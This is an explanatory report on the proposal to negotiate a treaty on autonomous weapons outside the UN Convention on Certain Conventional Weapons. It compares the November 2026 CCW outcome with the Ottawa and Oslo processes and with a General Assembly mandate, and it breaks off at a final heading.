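# An Ottawa-style standalone treaty process to ban autonomous weapons

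## The CCW talks on autonomous weapons and the outcome of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in a United Nations forum since 2014, but any one of them can block a decision there. Some governments and campaign groups want willing states to negotiate a treaty outside that forum. Their models are the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which came out of the Ottawa process, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. States concluded both treaties without the United States, Russia or China.

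An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition covers a drone that flies to an area, compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile and then strikes. It also covers some older systems, such as ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. It excludes a drone whose pilot picks the target over a video link. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed.

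Campaigners often call the treaty they want a ban, but it would prohibit only those weapons meeting this definition that lack meaningful human control or target people, and would regulate the rest. States have not agreed on what "meaningful human control" means. Roughly, the people using the weapon must understand how it will behave, limit where, for how long and against what it operates, and be able to stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose users cannot predict their behaviour and those aimed directly at people, and to restrict all others, according to the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Both versions would bar armies from fielding drones that hunt for people, but would probably let navies keep their missile-defence guns under conditions.

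### How the CCW works

Campaigners want to leave or bypass the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum for the talks. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework for restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its specific rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The parties adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter on disarmament diplomacy for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and his reports are the most detailed public account of the 2026 talks.

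A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, a rare case of states prohibiting a weapon before anyone had used it, had 111 parties in May 2026 by 日本時事新聞's count, against 128 for the convention itself. The United States and Russia could stay out of a sixth protocol as freely as they could stay out of a standalone treaty, but in the CCW they also have a say in whether the protocol is created.

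Any state party can block a decision in the CCW, on procedure as well as substance, because by practice the CCW decides by consensus, meaning that no party objects. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) points out that many international bodies settle agenda disputes by majority vote, but CCW parties cannot. He cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has drifted "from an aspiration to a requirement", which gives disproportionate leverage to any state willing to withhold its agreement.

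### From expert meetings to a set of "elements"

The parties first took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to hold informal meetings of experts on what CCW documents call lethal autonomous weapons systems. Those meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Fifth Review Conference (the parties hold one about every five years) then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties and working under a mandate they set. At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the conference could not agree to do so and extended the group's discussions instead.

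In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more definite task, with an end date of 2026. It was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Elements" are draft building blocks rather than a finished text. "Instrument" is deliberately neutral, since it can mean a treaty or something that obliges nobody, such as a declaration or a code of practice. States that wanted a treaty and states that did not could both accept the word, and they used it again in November 2026 for the same reason.

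The GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, based the work on a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that this draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. The working paper presenting the statement to the parties that November (United Nations, 2025) lists 44 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. By September 2026 Automated Decision Research, which tracks state positions, counted more than 70.

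On 4 September 2026, the final day of the group's last session, diplomats doubted that there would be any agreement because of American and Russian opposition, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group did adopt a report by consensus that day, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the agreed elements, the group characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack targets without operator intervention, and that can kill. The characterisation excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment of attack. For example, a cruise missile that an officer programs to hit a chosen building at a chosen time would not count.

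The elements also include measures to keep such systems within international humanitarian law, which requires armies, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm. Humans remain responsible, and states should operate the systems under a responsible human chain of command. States should limit the scale, duration and area of an operation and the types of target, and should make it possible, where feasible, to deactivate the weapon. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

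The report omits the prohibitions campaigners wanted. In August, the ICRC (2026) had called the July draft's characterisation "workable and principled" and singled out its paragraphs on prohibitions for support. After the session, it observed that the GGE had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had only restated general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable systems was dropped despite wide support. Austria's delegate gave a similar account at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but he still thought the elements were a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia also welcomed the report,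 but argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons in full, that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE's mandate was ending, so the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, had to decide what came next. The parties had three proposals to consider when it opened.

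Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of debating them again. Their proposal named no particular prohibition and left the protocol's content to the negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition of campaign groups, had also asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

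On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed a slower version (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). It also aimed at a draft protocol, but allowed two years to write it. Six days later, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states backed a resolution calling for CCW negotiations, though the text referred to an "instrument", not a protocol.

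The United States set out its own plan in a working paper of 4 November. It proposed a non-binding document, arguing that states could apply one immediately, without ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The conference then nearly failed over a different question. Russia objected to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak during the debates. Its target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted to let observers speak only in one slot at the end of the day, which would end as soon as any party complained that an observer was being "politicised". Ireland, speaking for the EU presidency, called this "a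 prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected to the conditions. The same dispute had prevented two smaller CCW meetings from adopting an agenda the week before. Disputes about observers had also disrupted earlier CCW meetings, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda, as Arete News reported from the opening session in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they still discussed the mandate, largely behind closed doors. The fullest account of those discussions is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and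 about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another disputed sentence suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

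The product changed several times between Friday afternoon and Saturday morning:

- On Friday afternoon the draft called for a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols.
- In the evening and overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no presumption.
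- At around 2:00 the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Some of this is hearsay, including the claim that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold blames Russia and the United States together in his headline, but the specific objections he reports from the last hours are all Russian. The American role is clearer in the 4 November paper and in the weakening of the text up to Thursday. The outcome is not in doubt. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News also uses the verb "elaborate", and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a compromise under which the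 resulting rules could be binding or optional.

### The four mandates compared

The table compares the three proposals with the text the parties adopted. The details come from Løvold's reports and from 日本時事新聞, which drew on the conference's final document and the states' working papers.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the Eighth Review Conference in 2031 | 10 a year |
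| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the parties' annual meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Chair (Schialer) | New protocol | Draft to the annual meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted text | Instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report to the annual meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

The adopted text uses the chair's deadline and the US figure for meeting days, which gives the GGE 20 days over two years. The seven states wanted more days than that in one year, and the group had just met for 30 days without agreeing on a single prohibition.

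Most of the commentary focused on the loss of "negotiate", but the verb may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty. That committee, however, knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the form of the GGE's document is undecided. The GGE must produce a document setting out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, and consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must then recommend what legal form the document should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The seven states had wanted to settle that question before the work began rather than at the end.

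The mandate does go further than the one from 2023. The GGE now has to write an instrument rather than just elements of one, and the conference formally endorsed the September elements as the starting point. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, saw two more years of delay. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

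The step's value depends on the consensus rule, which the parties wrote into the new mandate. The GGE meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and it must adopt its 2028 report by consensus. Either Russia or the United States can therefore keep a recommendation for a protocol out of that report, and either could also stop the parties from acting on one. On the morning the conference closed, Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would have to seek them elsewhere.

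## The case for a standalone process, and how one would run

*An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, makes the fullest argument for negotiating outside the CCW. It urges states to stop waiting and to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons through either a standalone process or the UN General Assembly. It examines how states concluded the Mine Ban Treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and identifies four features that those negotiations shared and the CCW talks lacked: a common purpose, decisions by vote, a deadline and wide participation.

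### What proponents think the CCW lacks

The governments that negotiated the three treaties had agreed before they began that there should be a treaty. In the CCW, some states want a treaty, others want voluntary guidelines, and Russia opposes any new rules, so delegates keep returning to the question of whether to negotiate at all. Human Rights Watch and the clinic think that these positions cannot be reconciled, and that committed states should therefore start without the rest, who can join later.

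Voting would remove the veto. The 2022 report argues that the veto favours the strongest states, although every state formally has one. A major power can block a proposal without much hesitation, while a small state that did the same might alienate allies it depends on. Even the possibility of a vote should make delegates readier to compromise, since holding out would no longer guarantee that they get their way.

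Each of the three processes had an end date from the start and took between seven and 15 months to produce a treaty. In July 2022, CCW parties could not agree whether to meet for 10 or 20 days the following year. The criticism that the CCW lacks deadlines is now weaker than the others, because the parties have since given the GGE two, 2026 and 2028. But both are deadlines for reports, and the group met the first without agreeing on any prohibition.

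Wide participation means including governments from every region, as well as UN agencies, the ICRC, campaign groups and survivors of the weapons. At the July 2022 session, Russia and India tried to stop campaign groups from commenting on a draft report, and interrupted one group as it spoke. Wide participation conflicts slightly with the common purpose, since a process reserved for committed states is not open to everyone. The organisers of the Ottawa Process dealt with this by letting uncommitted states attend as observers.

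All three cases the argument relies on ended in a treaty, and without a failed standalone process for comparison, nobody can tell which of the four features were necessary. The Ottawa and Oslo cases do show how governments got from a deadlocked CCW to a finished text in little more than a year.

### The Ottawa Process

In the mid-1990s the CCW's First Review Conference amended the convention's protocol on landmines but did not ban them. Seventy-five states that wanted a ban met in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. To take part, a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations. As the meeting closed, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the delegates to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

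Canada led the process with a core group of Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Governments worked on the text at conferences in Vienna in February 1997, Bonn in April, Johannesburg in May and Brussels in June. States that signed the Brussels Declaration, which committed them to negotiating a ban treaty by the end of the year, could take full part in the final negotiations. Other states could attend as observers, alongside UN agencies, the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

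The final conference ran in Oslo from 1 to 18 September 1997 and involved 120 states. Any substantive change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. The United States sought a geographic exception, looser definitions and the right to make reservations that would have slowed the treaty's entry into force. Campaigners lobbied successfully against these proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty without using its voting rule. One American negotiator later complained that campaign groups had sat at the table with almost the same standing as governments, and called it "a free for all". On 3 and 4 December, 14 months after Axworthy's challenge, 121 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

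### The Oslo Process

Ten years later Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many bomblets over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. Several governments had asked the CCW's Third Review Conference, in November 2006, for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that opposed it. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own process.

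The process that banned cluster munitions opened in Oslo in February 2007, where 46 states endorsed a declaration that set the goal of a treaty by the end of 2008. Norway's core group was Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, which had all first called for negotiations inside the CCW. More than 100 states came to the follow-up conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington.

Norway and its partners in the core group kept control of the drafting. They collected suggestions at each conference, decided which to accept and produced a clean text for the next one. In UN negotiations, by contrast, disputed options usually stay in the text in square brackets, as they did in Geneva in November 2026, and a few determined states can keep a weak option there until the end. Norway also sponsored delegates from poorer countries, with help from the UN Development Programme. Campaigners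 took part almost as fully as governments, though they could not formally propose wording or vote on the result.

In Wellington in February 2008, states that wanted to negotiate in the final round had to endorse a second declaration. This one committed them to the goal and also to a particular draft as the basis for the talks. The 107 states that met in Dublin adopted the convention by acclamation on 30 May, so the conference president did not need to use the power to put the whole treaty to a vote.

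### Why the declarations mattered as much as the votes

If all 120 states at a conference vote, a two-thirds rule lets 80 adopt a text and 41 block it, whereas under consensus a single state can block it. The usual formula counts only states "present and voting", so if 30 of the 120 abstained, 60 votes would be enough. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes two-thirds the default for adopting a treaty at an international conference, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

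The two-thirds voting rule in the Ottawa Process also made the draft treaty hard to change. A government that wanted to add an exception needed 80 of 120 votes, so 41 states that were content with the text could block it. This gave a large advantage to whoever had written the draft, which is one reason the make-up of the core group matters.

Voting alone would not have stopped opponents from spending the conference arguing about whether there should be a treaty, but the declarations did. In November 2026 the CCW parties spent their last night on whether to "negotiate" and whether the product would be a "protocol". In a standalone process, every government with a full seat would already have accepted both points in writing. Opponents would have to sign a commitment they disliked or attend only as observers. This requirement makes a group of 41 determined opponents unlikely, which probably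 explains why neither conference had to vote. The prospect of a vote may also have helped, but both processes combined voting rules with declarations, so their effects are hard to separate.

The declaration would be harder to write for autonomous weapons. The goal for landmines and cluster munitions was simply a ban, but supporters of this treaty disagree about which systems it should prohibit and which it should only regulate. In 2022 seven European states, including France, Germany and Norway, proposed outlawing only systems that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. A declaration that also ruled out autonomous weapons that target people, as campaigners want, might keep such governments away, while a vaguer one would allow them to join but leave the dispute to be settled in the negotiations.

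### A possible timetable

Norway took about three months to go from its announcement to an opening conference. A government that made a similar announcement in December 2026 could therefore open talks in March 2027, the month of the GGE's next session. The last column of the table applies the intervals of the Oslo Process to that starting date.

| Step | Ottawa Process | Oslo Process | Autonomous weapons at Oslo's pace |
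|---|---|---|---|
| Opening conference | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 | March 2027 |
| Further conferences | Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, February to June 1997 | Lima, Vienna and Wellington, May 2007 to February 2008 | June 2027 to March 2028 |
| Declaration required for the final talks | Brussels, June 1997 | Wellington, February 2008 | March 2028 |
| Adoption | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 | June 2028 |

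States would adopt the treaty 15 months after the process opens, in the year the GGE is due to report. If they waited for that report and opened their own process in March 2029, at the same pace they would adopt the treaty in June 2030.

This calculation is not a forecast, because the negotiators of the 1990s and 2000s knew which weapons they wanted to ban. The drafters of the new treaty would have to decide how much human control is enough, a question on which the GGE has made slow progress. They could, however, start from the elements of September 2026 and restore the paragraphs on prohibitions that the group removed to reach consensus.

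### Who wants to leave the CCW

The clearest call to leave the CCW came within hours of the conference's end. In Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, implored frustrated states to move the talks to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". The word "assembly" suggests the UN General Assembly at least as much as a conference of willing states. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York that the institute had cosponsored only that September, at which ministers and UN officials asked for negotiations to begin in the CCW.

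Stop Killer Robots has avoided committing to a venue. In its August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition told governments that the forum was "less important than starting the process itself", and that if some states refused to take part, the others should go ahead anyway. After the conference, it objected that the watered-down mandate did not genuinely open the way to a binding instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The coalition named no other venue in the reactions that reporters quoted that weekend.

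Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. In 2022 it had advised states to leave the forum, but in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (September 2026) it asked the Review Conference for a negotiating mandate. The two positions are compatible, since the organisation cares more about getting a treaty than about where it is negotiated. However, its detailed case for a standalone process dates from 2022.

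Governments have been more cautious. Austria called for clear rules on AI weapons the day after the conference closed, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026). On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of its parliament voted unanimously for a ban, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). Neither step was an offer to host negotiations, and no government appears to have made one publicly by early December. In 2006, Norway made its announcement before delegates left the building. But Canada launched the Ottawa Process at a separate meeting after the CCW had failed, so two weeks without an offer do not rule one out.

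Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks the states keenest on binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them outside a blocked CCW. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes his personal view that a new "Oslo Process" depends on whether the GGE produces anything meaningful in 2027 and 2028 and, if it does not, whether the majority has the will to act. If he is right, many governments will wait, and the later of the two timetables is the realistic one.

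Campaigners often cite large numbers of supporters, but these figures measure support for a treaty or for negotiations, not for leaving the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, wherever states negotiate it. Midway through the Review Conference it counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October, 163 countries backed a resolution asking the CCW to negotiate, and Brazil's joint statement of 2025 also referred to negotiations within the CCW. A government can belong to all of these groups and still refuse to attend a conference that the United States and Russia boycott. Nobody has published a count of the governments that would attend one.

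### Who could lead

The seven states that proposed a one-year negotiating mandate in Geneva are the obvious candidates for a core group. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups of both earlier processes, Belgium to Ottawa's and New Zealand to Oslo's. Only Brazil and Panama belonged to neither, and Brazil helped lead the negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban. Peru, another member of the Oslo group, supplied the chair whose two-year plan won majority support in November. The seven states' request for a CCW protocol does not rule them out, because several members of the Oslo group also tried the CCW first and led the standalone process after that failed.

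However, neither of the two convenors, Norway and Canada, is leading this time. Løvold reported that in October 2026 Norway still wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations" from the CCW. In 2022 Canada joined the United States in proposing non-binding principles and good practices. Another government would have to pay for the first conference, and its foreign minister would have to risk their reputation by committing to a date.

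The seven also include no African or Asian state. Norway's group had none either, while Canada's included South Africa and the Philippines. Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone would be natural additions because they put their names to a draft protocol in 2022, along with Panama and four other Latin American countries.

### Bad faith and legitimacy

Some CCW parties told Human Rights Watch privately in 2022 that they feared looking insincere if they opened talks elsewhere after years of urging the CCW to act. The report argues that the treaty matters more than the forum and that work in the CCW can continue in parallel. It also notes that in 2019 the parties agreed that the CCW offers "an appropriate framework", which implies that there may be others. That wording shows only that the parties did not promise to stay in the CCW, and it does little to address their fear of looking insincere.

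The events of November 2026 both weaken and strengthen this objection. The majority can now point out that it asked for negotiations and did not get them, even after conceding nearly every disputed word overnight. But the same governments joined the consensus on a new two-year mandate, and holding a rival conference in its first month would invite the accusation that they never meant to use it. They could reduce that risk by attending the GGE and offering it any text they draft outside, though small delegations would then have to cover two sets of meetings.

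A more serious version of the worry is that the CCW's other protocols may suffer if the most committed governments put their effort elsewhere. In *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), Stop Killer Robots described the CCW as an important part of international law and accused unnamed actors of deliberately undermining it. The parties had struggled that year to find a country willing to chair their annual meeting, which shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions. The risk to the other protocols gives governments a reason to keep attending CCW meetings, but it hardly justifies letting one state decide whether a treaty gets written.

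The other objection is that a treaty made outside the UN would lack legitimacy. This concerns political weight, since a treaty legally binds the states that ratify it wherever they negotiated it. Human Rights Watch replies that the UN was involved in the processes that produced the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. UN agencies advised the negotiators, and the Secretary-General is now depositary for both treaties, convenes the parties' meetings and receives their reports. Governments have also been willing to join. In 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, compared with 126 for the CCW, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110, which was within the range of the CCW's protocols.

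Those figures are evidence against the claim that states regard such treaties as second-class. But foreign ministries could not rely on them at the outset, when nobody knew how many states would sign. According to a legal commentary quoted by Human Rights Watch, some governments were positive, especially those that had backed negotiations on cluster munitions in the CCW, but any effort outside the UN was widely seen as "a political risk". Governments that see such a risk for autonomous weapons could ask the General Assembly to convene the talks instead, which would keep the talks within the UN while avoiding the consensus rule.

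## The alternatives: a General Assembly mandate, or staying in the CCW

All 193 UN members have a vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. If a majority passes a resolution to hold a treaty conference, the conference goes ahead whether or not the United States and Russia agree. The resolution sets the subject, the dates and the rules for taking decisions. It cannot make any state attend the conference or join the resulting treaty.

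### Two treaties that went through the Assembly

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is the closest precedent. Human Rights Watch traces it to frustration with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties failed to agree on a final declaration at their 2015 review conference. Later that year, 138 members of the General Assembly voted to set up a working group open to all states. The group met in Geneva in 2016 and voted to recommend negotiations. That October, 123 states in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, backed a resolution convening a UN conference to negotiate a "legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons". The full Assembly passed it in December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

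The conference met twice in New York. Delegations from 132 states heard experts and set out their positions during a week in March 2017, then negotiated the text over three weeks in June and July. A core group of Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa worked to win the support of neighbouring governments. Substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch vote alone would have blocked it. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, and none has joined the treaty.

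The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, took longer because the Assembly required the negotiating conference to decide by consensus. The United States had made this a condition of its support in 2009. The first conference, in July 2012, ended without a treaty after the United States asked for more time. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on the last day of a second conference, in March 2013. Supporters then took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

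The consensus rule delayed the Arms Trade Treaty by about nine months, but it also kept the largest arms exporters in the negotiations. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it. Russia and China abstained, and China joined in 2020. In 2028, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly negotiate in the GGE and, if a few states blocked the outcome, ask the General Assembly to adopt it. However, only three states opposed the Arms Trade Treaty. By 2028 Russia and the United States will have had two years to weaken the GGE's text, and it may not be worth adopting.

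### What this route gains and loses

An Assembly conference would have the UN's standing from the start, which addresses the concern about legitimacy. No government would have to take on the role of Norway or Canada, because the UN would supply the venue and the secretariat. Every UN member would have a full seat, including those that never joined the CCW. Future of Life Institute (2024), in a guide for diplomats, counts 66 such states and cites their absence as a reason not to treat the CCW as the only proper forum. These states can attend the GGE as observers but have no say in its decisions.

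Under a General Assembly mandate, the organisers give up control over who takes part. Only governments that had signed a declaration could take part fully in the Ottawa and Oslo conferences, whereas an Assembly conference has no such condition. The resolution that set up the 2017 nuclear ban talks stated their purpose, and the main opponents boycotted them, so the states that came mostly agreed on the aim. Russia and the United States might instead attend talks on autonomous weapons. They could not veto the text, but they could propose amendments, contest the rules and use up the time.

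Campaigners would probably also have less access under a General Assembly mandate. In the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban treaty, they could speak in the open plenary sessions, but neither they nor the ICRC could attend the closed meetings where states settled the final text. Human Rights Watch calls this "a serious omission" and a drawback of any Assembly process that follows the same model.

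Finding a majority in the General Assembly looks easier. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons. If all 193 members voted yes or no, a resolution to convene a conference would need 97 votes, so its sponsors could lose 66 of those supporters and still pass it. If the Assembly treated the matter as an "important question", for which the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority, they could lose 34. Support for the nuclear ban fell by 25 votes between the Assembly's decision to set up a working group and its decision to negotiate.

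The First Committee considers disarmament resolutions each October and November, so the next regular opportunity to seek a mandate is in autumn 2027. States adopted the nuclear ban treaty about seven months after the Assembly's resolution. At that pace they would finish an autonomous weapons treaty in July 2028, a month later than in a standalone process that opened in March 2027 and kept to Oslo's timetable. The Assembly can also act outside the autumn session, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty.

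### What the Assembly has voted for so far

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, but it has never voted to convene a treaty conference.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | That the Secretary-General collect states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That CCW parties complete the "elements", with a view to future negotiations |
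| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That CCW parties advance to negotiations on an instrument |

The full Assembly votes again on resolutions the committee approves, and the totals differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the two votes. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the first resolution in the plenary, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The plenary does not appear to have voted on the 2026 text by 5 December.

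The number of supporters has hardly changed in four years, but the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the next two. In 2026, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted no, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reported.

The 2023 resolution led to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report in which the Secretary-General summarised the views governments sent him. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. According to in den Bosch's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the GGE chair's briefing to that meeting, such initiatives cover topics that the group has little room to discuss because of its narrow mandate and few meeting days. The Assembly has not turned the consultations into negotiations.

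The 2026 resolution, as Løvold quotes it, asks the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". A government that voted for it could reasonably say it had endorsed the CCW as the forum. The word "instrument" is neutral, so the vote did not commit that government to a treaty either. To move the talks out of the CCW, the Assembly would have to decide to convene a conference itself, as it did in 2016, but nobody has yet put that question to a vote.

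### The American and Russian case for the CCW

Russia and the United States did the most to weaken the CCW's new mandate, yet they are among the firmest defenders of the CCW as a forum. In September 2026, Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the CCW was the best possible platform and that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States called it "the best and most credible forum" because it brings together the necessary expertise and "all of the key countries", according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. Both have an obvious interest in a forum where they hold a veto, but their arguments need to be answered on the merits.

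The United States wants the CCW to produce a non-binding text. It has argued since at least its 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, that autonomy can protect civilians. One of the paper's examples is a munition that destroys or deactivates itself so that it is not a hazard after the fighting. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the American government also fears a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it, and would deprive them of legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology. In a 2024 submission, the United States said that delegations to the GGE routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience.

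The November 2026 paper relies more on the argument that a voluntary text is faster and more flexible. A voluntary text is more flexible, because amending a treaty is slow. It is doubtful that it would be faster, since the American timetable set the first version for the end of 2029. The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force 17 months after its adoption, and a treaty adopted in June 2028 and ratified as quickly would be in force by November 2029.

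The two sides also disagree about what a voluntary text would do. The United States told the preparatory committee that states should exchange information on how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, to build confidence and inform the drafting. Human Rights Watch argues that guidelines might help standardise military practice, but would also legitimise any autonomous weapon whose users followed them.

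Russia goes further and rejects any new restrictions. It accepts that humans should control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how. It also argues that the CCW, because it decides by consensus, strikes a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests. In its view, some governments and campaigners use humanitarian concerns, often invented ones, to get weapons banned.

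The United Kingdom (2025) made a milder version of the argument about balance in a working paper, calling the CCW a vital forum for states with "diverse military and humanitarian objectives". India told the preparatory committee that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research, and warned against parallel mandates.

Human Rights Watch replies that treaty supporters also have security concerns, including an arms race and the spread of cheap autonomous weapons to armed groups. A treaty could cover development and production, whereas humanitarian law mainly governs use. The idea of balance is also flawed, because existing law stays as it is if the parties cannot agree, which favors governments that want no new rules over those that want them.

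### Japan's argument about participation

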